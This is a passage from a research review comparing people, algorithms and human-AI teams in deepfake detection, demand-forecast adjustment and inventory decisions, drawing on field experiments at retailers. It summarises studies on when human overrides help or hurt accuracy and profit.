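All three losses for people are statistically significant, but the model's only significant loss is on upside-down videos. The results are good evidence that people use whole-face perception to detect fakes, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use anything similar. Turning the video upside down hurt the model more than it hurt people. The model's other two losses are estimated from 50 clips each, with a standard error of about four points, so each could still be as large as the human loss.

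The alterations also caused different kinds of mistakes. Turning videos upside down made the recruited participants 9.1 points less accurate on real clips but did not significantly affect their accuracy on fakes, perhaps because any upside-down face looks a little wrong. Misaligning faces and covering eyes mainly reduced accuracy on fakes, by 7.7 and 6.3 points, which suggests that these alterations hid the flaws that reveal a fake.

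People and the model made different mistakes on other clips too. The model was right on 10 of the 14 grainy, blurry or dark clips, and the recruited crowd on 8. A second person in the picture was associated with a drop of 21.8% in the model's accuracy on real videos, while people did slightly better when two people appeared. The crowd and the model both failed on only two of the 50 clips, one of them extremely blurry and the other filmed from a low angle with glare on the actress's glasses. Someone who always knew whether to trust the crowd or the model would therefore have scored 96%, but participants had no reliable way to tell which of the model's verdicts were wrong.

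### Detectors and unfamiliar fakes

The model that Groh and colleagues tested had won the competition that supplied most of their videos, and it had trained on clips from that competition. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors without that advantage. They tested people and detectors separately, not in teams, on still faces and on videos.

For the still faces, 2,203 students each rated 100 real photographs and 100 faces generated by StyleGAN2, a program from 2020. The better of two detectors was right 97% of the time, while the students were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The students called 69% of the fake faces real.

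For the videos, another 1,901 students rated 70 clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and this time they scored higher than the detectors, with 63% against 49% and 39%. Neither detector had been trained on clips from this collection. The better one caught 83% of the fakes only because it labeled most clips fake, including 86% of the real ones. About half of the students watched without sound, which kept audio from deciding the result.

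An earlier comparison, *Deepfake detection* (2020), used 120 videos from the same competition and two detectors trained on other collections. The detectors performed poorly on fakes that people found very easy to spot. Unaided people scored fairly consistently on this competition's clips, with 66% in the study by Groh and colleagues, 63% in the one by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues and about 60% in a third experiment, described below. The detectors in the first two of these studies scored between 39% and 80%. The clips differed, but the detectors' training probably explains much of that spread.

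Speech detectors can fail even more sharply. In *Warning*, a study of artificial speech, detectors separated real from fake perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, when they had trained on similar recordings. On unfamiliar recordings their AUROC fell to 25%, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to rate real speech as more suspicious than fake speech. Individual listeners scored about 74% without practice and 76% after hearing examples of fakes. Averaging the listeners' answers for each clip raised their score to about 95%, nearly as good as the detectors on similar recordings and far better than the detectors on unfamiliar ones.

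### Machine assistance on phone calls

Another way to help a detector is to make the fake harder to produce. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for detecting calls in which a criminal uses a cloned voice. The person answering asks the caller to do something that voice-cloning software handles badly, such as whispering or talking through a cupped hand. The researchers recorded 100 people doing such tasks and made 1.6 million cloned samples from the recordings. Their detector had an AUROC of 56% on ordinary speech, barely above guessing, and 88.7% with the ten most useful tasks.

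They then compared people, the detector and two kinds of team on a harder set with equal numbers of real and fake samples:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 72.6% |
| Person who sees the detector's verdict | 79.4% |
| Person decides, but the detector takes over when the person is unsure | 84.5% |
| Detector alone | 87.7% |

Mittal and colleagues describe human intuition and machine precision as complementary. Both teams outperformed people alone, but neither outperformed the detector alone, and accuracy rose as the detector gained more control. In the better team, people decided 56% of the cases and the detector 44%.

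People who saw the detector's advice seem to have gone wrong mainly by keeping their own wrong answers when the detector was right. In the same study, the detector's advice corrected 45.4% of people's mistakes when it was right and misled people in 29.8% of cases when it was wrong. If people's errors and the detector's errors are unrelated, the person starts out wrong and the detector right on about 24% of samples. People kept their wrong answer on just over half of those, which put the team 13 points below the detector. They also kept their own right answer against a wrong verdict on about 6% of samples, which raised the team's accuracy by 6 points. This gives an estimated team accuracy of 87.7 − 13 + 6, or about 81%, close to the measured 79.4%. The false alarms and misses that people picked up from the detector account for less than three points.

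These fractions also imply that a person with the last word would do less harm, and could even help, if the detector were weaker, because there would be fewer right verdicts to discard and more wrong ones to overrule. Mittal and colleagues propose a system for call centres that follows a related idea, in the opposite order from the team they tested. It accepts the detector's confident verdicts and sends the uncertain ones to a person.

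### People and detectors on newer fakes

Recent studies give a clearer picture of people than of detectors, and much of their material is older than their publication dates suggest. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) collected 960 judgments from online workers in October 2025. The 96 videos came from collections published in 2022 and 2024, and some had altered sound as well as pictures. Workers rarely called a real video fake but missed many of the fakes. Ten workers judged each video, but combining their answers could not identify the fakes that most of them missed. This limits how much we can expect from the crowds in the earlier experiments, because averaging doesn't remove errors that most people share.

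In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested 110 people on two older video collections. Participants scored 63.3% on FakeAVCeleb, from 2021, and 59.5% on clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. They learned the right answer after each clip, and when they later judged the same clips again, their scores rose to 68% on both collections. That gain is modest given that they could have remembered some of the answers. They also overrated their accuracy by about 12 points. Hashmi and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the same FakeAVCeleb clips.

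In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on still faces from five generators, including OpenAI's GPT-5 image generator from 2025. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but faces from the more advanced ones were not necessarily harder to spot. Teaching people which flaws to look for improved their accuracy in most conditions, usually by more when the lesson covered the generator that made the faces. The 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant decline. These findings may not apply to videos, since Pehlivanoglu and colleagues got different results for still faces and videos.

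The most relevant evidence on detectors comes from fakes that people posted online. Soprano and colleagues point to Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of such material from 2024, on which detectors did much worse than on laboratory collections. Results like the 97.5% on FakeAVCeleb are therefore little evidence of how well a detector will do on a newly posted video. Both detectors and generators have improved since 2020, but none of these studies tests a current detector on videos from the generators of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 studies also don't include a human-AI team. Groh and colleagues and Mittal and colleagues measured people, detector and team on the same material, but they used fakes from 2024 or earlier.

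### Choosing a detector, a person or a team

The choice depends mainly on whether the detector has proved accurate on the kind of fake it will have to detect. An organisation can test this by collecting recent examples whose origin it knows and scoring both the detector and its own reviewers on them. If the detector is clearly better, letting one reviewer overrule it will probably lower accuracy. That arrangement reduced accuracy by seven points on the competition clips and eight on the phone calls. The organisation needs to repeat the test as new generators appear, because a detector can go from near-perfect to useless without any sign of the change in its confidence scores.

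People are a better choice than a detector that has not been tested on the type of fake they face, or has failed such a test. They should judge without seeing its output, because a detector's confident errors on the political videos made viewers less accurate. However, one person typically judges only 60% to 66% of videos correctly when half are fake. Several people judging independently do better on most material, and they can also consider who posted the video and whether the speaker would plausibly say what it shows.

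A team makes most sense when people and the detector handle different cases. The detector can decide where it is confident and has a good record, and people can decide where it is unsure. This would have worked on the competition clips, where the model gave seven of its ten failures a 50% score. It would not have caught the fake political videos, so a sensible rule would also send people any video that differs noticeably from the detector's training material, whatever its score.

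When fakes are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber the fakes it catches. In most of these experiments about half of the material was fake, but on a news site or social network the share may be tiny. Suppose ten out of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 4% of real videos, roughly the competition winner's rates on the 50 clips. It would flag about eight fakes and 400 real videos. A reviewer as accurate as the recruited participants would clear 300 of the 400 false alarms but also dismiss three or four of the eight fakes. Besides watching the flagged clips, the reviewer therefore needs evidence that the detector lacks, such as the original recording or confirmation from the person shown.

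## Adjusting an algorithm's demand forecasts

Demand planners, who forecast how much of each product customers will buy, often have information that the algorithm lacks, whereas people checking a ten-second clip for deepfakes usually have little. A planner may have heard that a competitor has run out of stock or that the marketing team has moved a promotion forward by a week. Even so, planners' changes to an algorithm's forecasts improve them only about half the time, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, teams working with numeric data performed worse than AI alone by more than one standard deviation. Results are better when planners step in only for certain products or at certain steps, or when the algorithm sets how much weight their judgment gets.

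### How planners change a forecast

A large retailer needs a separate demand forecast for every product, often for every store and day. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, collected 30 million such forecasts from one European retailer for 2019 alone. That is too many to make by hand, so an algorithm estimates demand from past sales and other data such as prices, discounts and weather. Planners then review some of the forecasts and change the ones they disagree with. These changes are called *judgmental adjustments*. The retailer uses the final forecasts to order stock.

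Planners learn things from colleagues and customers that never reach the algorithm. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) mentions new marketing plans, changes to displays, other customers with a prior claim on the stock, and factories that reroute a product to a different warehouse. One-off events are especially hard for an algorithm. It can estimate the effect of a tenth discount on a yoghurt from the previous nine, but it has no past examples of a street festival outside one store.

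However, the algorithm may already have accounted for the discount. Suppose it forecasts sales of 150 yoghurts, 50 of them because of a discount. A planner who adds another 50 for the discount has counted it twice. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, KLU's summary of the study by Khosrowabadi and colleagues, reports that planners tended to overcompensate in this way for both discounts and weather.

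### Measuring what an adjustment adds

The usual measure is *forecast value added*, the error before the adjustment minus the error after it:

value added = |sales − algorithm's forecast| − |sales − planner's forecast|

A positive result means that the planner helped. In the following example, two products each sell 100 units:

| Product | Algorithm | Planner | Error before | Error after | Value added |
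|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 105 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Second | 104 | 125 | 4 | 25 | −21 |
| Average | | | 7 | 15 | −8 |

The planner improved one of the two forecasts, but the average error more than doubled because the bad change added four times as much error as the good one removed. A company that looked only at the average might ban adjustments and lose the improvement on the first product, but if it counted only successes, it would think the planner was doing no harm.

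An adjustment helps when sales end up on the planner's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. For the first product, the midpoint is 97.5, and sales of 100 were above it. For the second, it is 114.5, and sales were well below it. A planner can therefore be right about the direction and still make the forecast worse by changing it more than twice as much as necessary.

To calculate value added, a company has to keep the algorithm's original forecast, which some systems overwrite. *Phorecaster365* (2026) presents a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system that saves the forecast from every stage for this purpose. The paper also warns against ranking planners by their errors, since the best planners may get the products that are hardest to forecast.

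Many studies divide the error by actual sales, so that products with large and small sales count equally. This penalises high forecasts more than low ones. If a shop sells five units, a forecast of 20 is wrong by 300%, while the lowest possible forecast, zero, is wrong by 100%.

### Half of the changes help

The planners studied by Khosrowabadi and colleagues adjusted about 5% of the AI's forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, and improved only half of the ones they changed. On average, their adjustments did not make the forecasts more accurate. How often they intervened depended on the product's price, freshness and discounts. When they had information the AI lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's actions, KLU puts their chance of improving the forecast at more than 70%.

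Results at other companies look similar. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied one method of analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the products.

Khosrowabadi and colleagues found that large increases were common but often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate. Under the midpoint rule, a planner who doubles a forecast from 20 to 40 improves it only if the shop sells more than 30, which is 50% more than the AI forecast. The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to planners' optimism, but part of it could also come from the way shops record demand. A planner who cuts a forecast usually cuts the stock too, and a shop can't sell more than it has, so the low forecast may look accurate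 even when customers wanted more.

*Light-touch forecasting*, a study of more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two companies, found that planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and judging the size of a decrease, but poor at judging the size of an increase. The paper introduces a procedure that uses planners only for what they do well. It was about as accurate as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%.

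### An experiment with three levels of human involvement

These records show what happened to the forecasts that planners chose to change. Revilla and colleagues ran a field experiment to find out what happens when a company gives people more or less influence. They ran it at a multinational consumer goods supplier that was forecasting orders from one of China's largest online retailers. Fifteen forecasters took part, each with more than four years of experience in online retail.

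The forecasting system combined a neural network with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own past values. It worked in six steps:

1. Match the retailer's product codes with the supplier's.
2. Estimate the retailer's share of national demand for each product.
3. Multiply that share by the supplier's national forecast.
4. Decide how much weight to give this result and how much to give the retailer's own forecast.
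5. Produce a forecast for the next 13 weeks.
6. Review and release it.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. Under *automation* (873 products), the AI carried out every step alone. Under *adjustable automation* (746), people could intervene in steps 2 and 4, for example to raise a region's share because of a promotion. Under *augmentation* (269), people worked with the AI on all six steps. *Augmentation* here refers to how much people intervened, not to human augmentation.

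Revilla and colleagues treated products launched within the previous six months as uncertain, because they had little sales history, and older products as predictable. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand, estimated for week 50:

| Arrangement | New, 2 weeks ahead | New, 13 weeks ahead | Established, 2 weeks ahead | Established, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
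| Automation | 81% | 105% | 50% | 159% |
| Adjustable automation | 100% | 92% | 31% | 135% |
| Augmentation | 199% | 223% | 55% | 78% |

For new products, involving people in every step more than doubled the error in forecasts both two and 13 weeks ahead. For established products, it halved the error 13 weeks ahead but made no significant difference two weeks ahead. Revilla and colleagues think people mistake random ups and downs for real changes when they have little history to go on or are looking only a short way ahead. They think that people with a long record to go on can recognise what is unusual and use what they know about a product's life cycle.

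Limiting people to two steps was the safest arrangement. For established products, it did significantly better than AI alone, cutting the error by 39% at two weeks ahead and by 15% at 13 weeks. For new products, it did not differ significantly from AI alone at either horizon.

### What the random assignment supports

Products were randomly assigned to the three arrangements, so better results under one are unlikely to reflect easier products. However, the researchers capped the number of products in augmentation because it took so much of the forecasters' time. If the cap excluded certain kinds of product, the groups would no longer be comparable.

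The researchers therefore also adjusted for price, speed of sale, product category and the retailer's own grading of products. They used augmented inverse propensity weighting, which combines two models. One estimates how likely each product was to end up in each arrangement, and gives more weight to products that ended up in an unlikely one. The other predicts the forecast error from the product's features. The final estimate is reliable if either model is right, but neither model can correct for unmeasured differences.

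Random assignment supports conclusions about the arrangements, but not about why new and established products differ. Product age was not randomly assigned, and new products may be unusual in ways other than uncertainty. The figures for new products under augmentation also come from a small group, because about 27% of all the products were new, which would put only about 73 of them in that arrangement.

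It is also unclear how the 13-week error is defined, because part of its description fits a ratio of forecast to actual demand better than an error. If it is a ratio, with 100% as perfect, the averages would still favour augmentation for established products and count heavily against it for new ones. The 50 weeks ended in April 2020, so the final forecasts covered the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when buying habits in China were far from normal.

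*Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (Ma, 2020), a master's thesis on the same project, includes a group of people working alone, which the published comparison lacks. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the average error was 165% for the supplier's old manual process, 66% for AI alone, 60% with people in two steps and 82% with people in all steps. Both teams therefore beat people alone, but neither differed significantly from AI alone when new and established products were taken together. The manual process lacked the retailer's own forecasts, so some of its disadvantage came from poorer information. Compared with AI alone, the retailer's inventory was 25% lower with people in two steps and 33% higher with people in all steps.

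Other evidence complicates the advice to leave uncertain products to the AI. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which used data from a large retailer, found that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when history was short or uncertainty high. Their overrides could do harm when colleagues with other interests put pressure on them. The two findings are compatible if the improvement came from being selective. A manager who overrides a few forecasts for a good reason differs from a team that has to handle every step for every product assigned to it. Someone with real news about a new product should probably still use it to adjust the forecast.

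### Letting the algorithm weight human judgment

In judgmental adjustment, the planner has the last word. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested a method that gives it to the algorithm instead. In *Human-Guided Learning*, people supply their judgment and the algorithm learns from past results how much it is worth. It does so through repeated rounds of weighting, each of which has roughly this form:

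final forecast = w × human judgment + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

Suppose a planner's forecasts for past promotions were 40 units above the algorithm's, but sales exceeded the algorithm's forecasts by only 10. A weight of 0.25 on the planner's adjustments would have been right for those promotions. If the algorithm now forecasts 100 units and the planner 140, the same weight gives a combined forecast of 110, which still reflects what the planner knows about the promotion but removes most of the exaggeration.

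In a laboratory experiment and a field study, Brau and colleagues found the method more accurate than judgmental adjustment and three other ways of combining people and algorithms: correcting people's forecasts statistically, averaging the two forecasts, and using human judgment as an input to the model. It did about as well as a similar method called Integrative Judgment Learning, and better in some circumstances. Walton College's *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting* says both methods do better because forecasters share their information and then let the algorithm take over, which reduces the effect of their biases. *Merge People and Tech for Expert Demand Planning*, an article from ASCM, a trade association for supply-chain managers, says the approach works especially well when people can identify special events. These comparisons show which way of combining judgment and algorithm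 is best, but synergy would also require the combination to be more accurate than the algorithm alone.

*Predictably Unpredictable?*, a study of Canyon Bicycles, provides that evidence. The company has to forecast sales of new bicycles with no sales history, and frequent shortages make its past sales figures misleading. A machine-learning model that used data on comparable past products had a 24% lower error than the company's experts. Adding the experts' forecasts to the model cut the error by a further 14%. If each reduction is relative to the previous step, the total reduction was about 35%. The team beat both the experts and the AI, even though the experts alone were less accurate than the AI.

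Companies that want to keep ordinary adjustments can correct them afterwards. If planners have consistently forecast too high, for instance, a program can scale their next forecasts down. A similar debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts in *Forecast value added in demand planning*.

Adding a second person is less promising. In two experiments, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, asked people to act as supervisors choosing between the AI's forecast and a planner's revision. Supervisors who saw how often revisions improved forecasts overall were still too optimistic about the revisions. Breaking the success rates down by the direction and size of the change sometimes led supervisors to use the guidance more, particularly when it was detailed and the rates differed widely.

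### How planners react to AI

A better algorithm helps only if planners leave its forecasts unchanged when they are right. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when the algorithm is an AI system. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one.

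Planners mostly adjusted the forecasts sensibly, lowering those that had been running too high, raising those that had been too low, and making smaller changes as the algorithm improved. But they made larger changes after poor forecasts from an AI system than after equally poor ones from a traditional model. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails.

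The retailer's new system differed from the old one in accuracy as well as in name, so separating the two effects requires the laboratory evidence, where performance was equal. A stronger reaction may be right when a forecast is badly wrong and needs a large correction, but it is harmful when planners mistake a run of bad luck for a broken system. The researchers advise training planners to step in only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor's supply problems.

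Adjustments affect profit as well as accuracy. At a chain of spare-parts shops, letting merchants override forecast inputs raised profitability by 4.92% on average, according to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*.

### Language models as forecasters and adjusters

A large language model might take over part of the planner's job because, unlike a conventional algorithm, it can read an email about next week's promotion. In *Human vs Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023) compared sales forecasts by 123 people and five language models for 24 products from an Australian food company. The people were business students who had completed a forecasting course and had an average of about a year and a half of business experience. They saw each product's sales for 24 past periods, a statistical forecast for the next one, whether the product would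 be on promotion, and whether competitors' activity would raise or lower sales. The language models received the same information as text.

GPT-4's average error was 0.7 percentage points higher than people's, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did significantly worse than people, by 15 and 9 points. Most of the extra error came from promotions, which raised people's error by about 3 points and GPT-3.5's by about 30. Each model made at most one forecast per product, so the estimates are very uncertain, and the study could have missed a difference of about 5 points in either direction between GPT-4 and people.

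The journal version, *Humans vs. large language models* (2025), reports the same five models, which the researchers tested in August 2023, so it doesn't show what language models can do now. In more recent work, researchers have a language model revise a specialised model's forecast instead of asking a chatbot for a number.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built such a system at the travel company Trip.com. They tested it on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route, where demand falls sharply during the Spring Festival holiday. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, produced the first forecast from past sales alone. A language model then looked up the holiday dates, retrieved sales from the same holiday a year earlier, and replaced the forecast for those days. It could not alter the sales history or the original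 forecast, and had to record its evidence for every change. The table gives the average percentage error:

| Method | Nine-day holiday | Whole 23-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM alone | 263% | 131% |
| Prophet, a standard program supplied with holiday dates | 156% | 83% |
| TimesFM revised by the language model | 33% | 22% |

This is a large improvement, but on only one series. Much of it came from copying the previous year's holiday pattern, which a simple rule might also have done. Liao and colleagues didn't test such a rule or ask planners to revise the same forecasts. When the system revised a 126-day forecast covering four holidays, the result had the lowest error during every holiday, but its average error in tickets over the whole period was about the same as Prophet's. The system can also store lessons from its past mistakes. In a small test on ordinary weeks, these made the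 second week's forecast slightly worse and the third week's better.

Two systems from late 2026 bring language models closer to what planners do. *JudgeCast* (2026) splits an adjustment into two decisions. A language model first judges how circumstances such as a promotion affect each part of the forecast period. It then chooses the size of the correction based on past cases with the same pattern of judgments and the corrections made in them. This directly addresses the planners' main weakness, which is that they often get the direction right but the size wrong.

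*TimeHF 2.0* (2026), a system for large retail supply chains, still relies on planners' knowledge but lets them supply it in ordinary language. They describe a promotion, including which products it covers, when the build-up starts and when demand should ease. A language model converts the description into a form that the forecasting model can combine with sales data, so planners don't have to work out how many extra units to add. A planner who describes a promotion to such a system and then raises its forecast by hand would be counting the promotion twice.

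## Overriding an inventory algorithm: effects on profit

Shops use demand forecasts to decide what to stock, so changing a forecast helps only if it improves those decisions. Two large field experiments with American car-parts retailers measured how profit changed when merchants, the head-office buyers who decide which parts the shops carry, could intervene. Letting merchants overrule an algorithm cut profit by 5.77% in the earlier experiment, but letting them change the forecasts that an algorithm used raised profit by 4.92% in the later one.

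### Unequal costs of forecasting too high and too low

When a shop runs out of a part, it loses the profit on every sale it misses. If it stocks too many, it has to store them and tie up money in them. In the earlier pastry example, a forecast 12 units too high cost the shop $24 a day, while one five units too low cost it $40.

Economists call this trade-off the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) writes the cost of each unit of unmet demand as c_u and the cost of each surplus unit as c_o. Stocking one more unit pays as long as

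(chance that it sells) × c_u > (chance that it doesn't) × c_o

The best stock level is therefore the one that covers all demand with probability c_u / (c_u + c_o). Each missing pastry costs the shop $8 and each leftover one costs $2, so this probability is 8/10, or 80%. If the shop stocked the median of its expected demand, it would run out about half the time, which is too often because a missing pastry costs more than a leftover one.

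An inventory algorithm can add this safety margin after making the forecast. If it does, a merchant who raises the forecast to avoid running out of stock adds a second margin for the same risk.

Accuracy and profit can also move in opposite directions, because forecast errors affect profit more for some products than for others. A merchant who improves the forecast for one profitable part but worsens the forecasts for three cheap ones may increase both the average error and the company's profit.

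### Letting merchants change the forecasts

The later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), randomly assigned 17,476 products from 96 suppliers to two groups. For one group, the algorithm used its own forecasts. For the other, 24 merchants could change the forecasts first. On average, a product came up for review in 26 shops, and the chain added it to about five and removed it from about 21.

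The two groups had similar profit margins, past stock levels, supplier sizes and shares of new products. The test statistics for these comparisons imply that the algorithm worked alone on only about 15% of the products. The analysis used 454,252 combinations of product and shop, but the number of products is a better guide to the strength of the evidence, because each product was in the same group in every shop that sold it.

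The merchants' advantage held in all seven checks, which included assuming higher and lower storage costs, reducing the influence of extreme profits, and leaving out products that sold nothing. The evidence was weakest when the researchers excluded products whose sales depend on each other, but the result was still statistically significant.

Competition for shelf space could still exaggerate the gain. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) shows mathematically that experiments that assign items at random can overstate the value of better forecasts when the items share limited capacity. If merchants' changes led their products to take shelf space from products in the other group, profit would rise in the first group and fall in the second. Changing the forecasts for every product would then raise profit by less than 4.92%.

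### Motivation, opportunity and ability

The researchers expected merchants to help most when they had the motivation, opportunity and ability to improve on the algorithm. They measured motivation by a product's total profit margin in the previous year (units sold times profit per unit). They assumed merchants had more opportunity when a product was in its growth stage, because the algorithm had little history to learn from, and more ability when the supplier was large, presumably because large suppliers can tell merchants more about the market.

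All three were associated with a larger gain in profit from merchants' changes. Being new added by far the most to the merchants' advantage, about ten times as much as having a large supplier. However, only 521 of the products were new, and fewer than 100 of those would have been in the group that the algorithm handled alone.

The effects on accuracy were less consistent. The table gives the average squared error, adjusted for the number of shops under review:

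| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 | −29% |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 | +23% |
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 | −61% |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | 0% |
| Large supplier | 1.64 | 1.49 | −9% |
| Small supplier | 3.12 | 3.04 | −3% |

Only the improvements for high-margin and new products are statistically significant. Merchants improved accuracy about equally for large and small suppliers but raised profit significantly more for large ones, so a company that judged merchants by forecast error alone would have missed the difference in profit.

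Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, high-margin and low-margin alike, so they were not simply ignoring the less valuable ones. They may have taken more care over the valuable ones. Even without extra care, good changes to those products would be worth more because each had more money at stake. The effect on forecast error differed significantly between high-margin and low-margin products, which favours extra care as the explanation.

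### Testing for private information

Merchants could have improved the forecasts without knowing anything special about individual products. If an algorithm always forecasts too low, for example, raising everything will help. To separate the two, Kesavan and colleagues calculated how merchants' changes affected the variance of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around their average:

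change in error variance = variance of the merchants' changes + 2 × covariance

The covariance between the algorithm's errors and the merchants' changes is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The first term is always positive because any change adds noise. Merchants therefore reduce the scatter only if their corrections outweigh the noise they add.

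The variance of their changes was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the error variance fell by 1,768. Dividing 2,065 by 2,361 gives 0.87, so about nine of every ten units merchants added to or took off a forecast were justified on average. Changes reduce the error variance if more than five in ten units are justified, which is the midpoint rule for single adjustments applied to the average. Merchants seem to have known which forecasts were wrong, and in which direction. They weren't just raising or lowering everything, because the average change was only 0.32 units.

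This also means the 4.92% gain did not come with a loss of accuracy overall. But accuracy and profit diverged when the researchers compared particular groups of products.

### Letting merchants veto the algorithm

The earlier experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), let merchants override a tool that flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular shops. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the tool used local car registrations, weather and each product's history to forecast sales in each shop. Merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the parts on the shelves.

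To find out whether the merchants were right, the retailer followed their vetoes in some shops for 12 months and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial involved more than 30,000 products. Because the retailer kept the same part in some shops and removed it from others, the researchers could compare the profit from each choice.

The average loss was 5.77%, but results differed greatly between products. Vetoes raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products but lowered it for mature and declining ones, which were the vast majority. The researchers suggest that merchants learn about new parts from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore sees which parts are failing before an independent retailer has any sales to analyse. The researchers learned in interviews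 that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time.

In the earlier experiment, the team did worse than the algorithm alone, so there was no synergy on average. There may have been synergy in the later experiment, but this is unproven because neither experiment tested merchants without an algorithm.

### Why the two results differ

A different mix of new and old products cannot explain the reversal. Only 3% of the products in the later experiment were new, yet merchants raised profit on average. They raised it even on established products with high margins, whereas vetoes in the earlier experiment reduced profit on mature and declining products.

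The difference in what merchants could change is a better explanation. With a veto, merchants could only keep parts that the tool had marked for removal, so those who were too attached to old products would always err by keeping too many, and nothing corrected their errors afterwards. In the later experiment, merchants could raise or lower a forecast, but the algorithm still determined what to stock, so a slightly exaggerated forecast might not have changed the selection. This fits Brau and colleagues' finding that people's judgment helps more when an algorithm determines how it is used.

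Laboratory evidence points the same way. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Flicker (2025) that takes a manager's forecast, corrects its usual biases, and calculates the order from the result. Across eight experiments, this method did better than both managers' own orders and algorithmic benchmarks. But no field experiment has tested the explanation directly by randomly assigning products at one retailer to vetoes, forecast changes or neither.

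The two experiments also involved different decisions. The earlier one covered only parts the tool had flagged as weak sellers, while the later one also included parts the chain was adding to shops. The 5.77% and 4.92% therefore describe different groups of products, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

Merchants may have known more in the later experiment, but both studies suggest that their knowledge of new products was a strength. Both experiments may have involved the same retailer, since in 2021 Kesavan and Kushwaha were planning further experiments with the retailer from the first. If so, merchants could have learned from the earlier result and become more selective, but neither experiment tested this.

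The quality of the algorithms is another possible explanation. A weak algorithm leaves more errors for merchants to correct, and the errors for new products in the later experiment were large. To measure the effect of algorithm quality, researchers would have to give merchants a better and a worse algorithm for similar products.

Neither experiment varied merchants' pay, although other research suggests that incentives affect whether people follow an algorithm's advice. In a laboratory study by Greiner and colleagues (2025), people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, argue that supermarket managers may depart from the advice of a system designed to minimise cost when their own incentives differ from that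 goal.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a case where other people's incentives seem to have done harm. Managers at a car-parts retailer decided what to stock in company shops and in independently owned ones, whose owners were more reluctant to spend money on stock. When managers overrode the model, they chose less stock 7% of the time for company shops but 37% of the time for independent shops, where those decisions were often worse. Managers overrode the model in 48% of all decisions and probably should not have done so in 38%, so only about one override in five was justified.

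### Choosing which overrides to allow

The later profit experiment suggests that merchants could raise profit nearly as much by reviewing far fewer products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's total margin and divided them into ten equal groups. The top two groups accounted for 97% of the total gain from merchants' changes. The top three accounted for 107%, because merchants lowered profit in some of the lower-ranked groups. A company already knows last year's margins, so it could easily limit reviews to the top 30% of products. The cut-off needs testing on new data, since the researchers chose it using the same results they used to estimate its benefit. New products also need a separate rule, because they have no margin from the previous year.

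In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the number of overrides instead. Their policy, designed for systems that restock smart vending machines, gives people a fixed number of overrides for each round of decisions, so they have to save them for the cases where they expect overriding to help most. Unlike a cut-off based on margin, this lets people act on news about any product, but it works only if they can tell which of their overrides are valuable.

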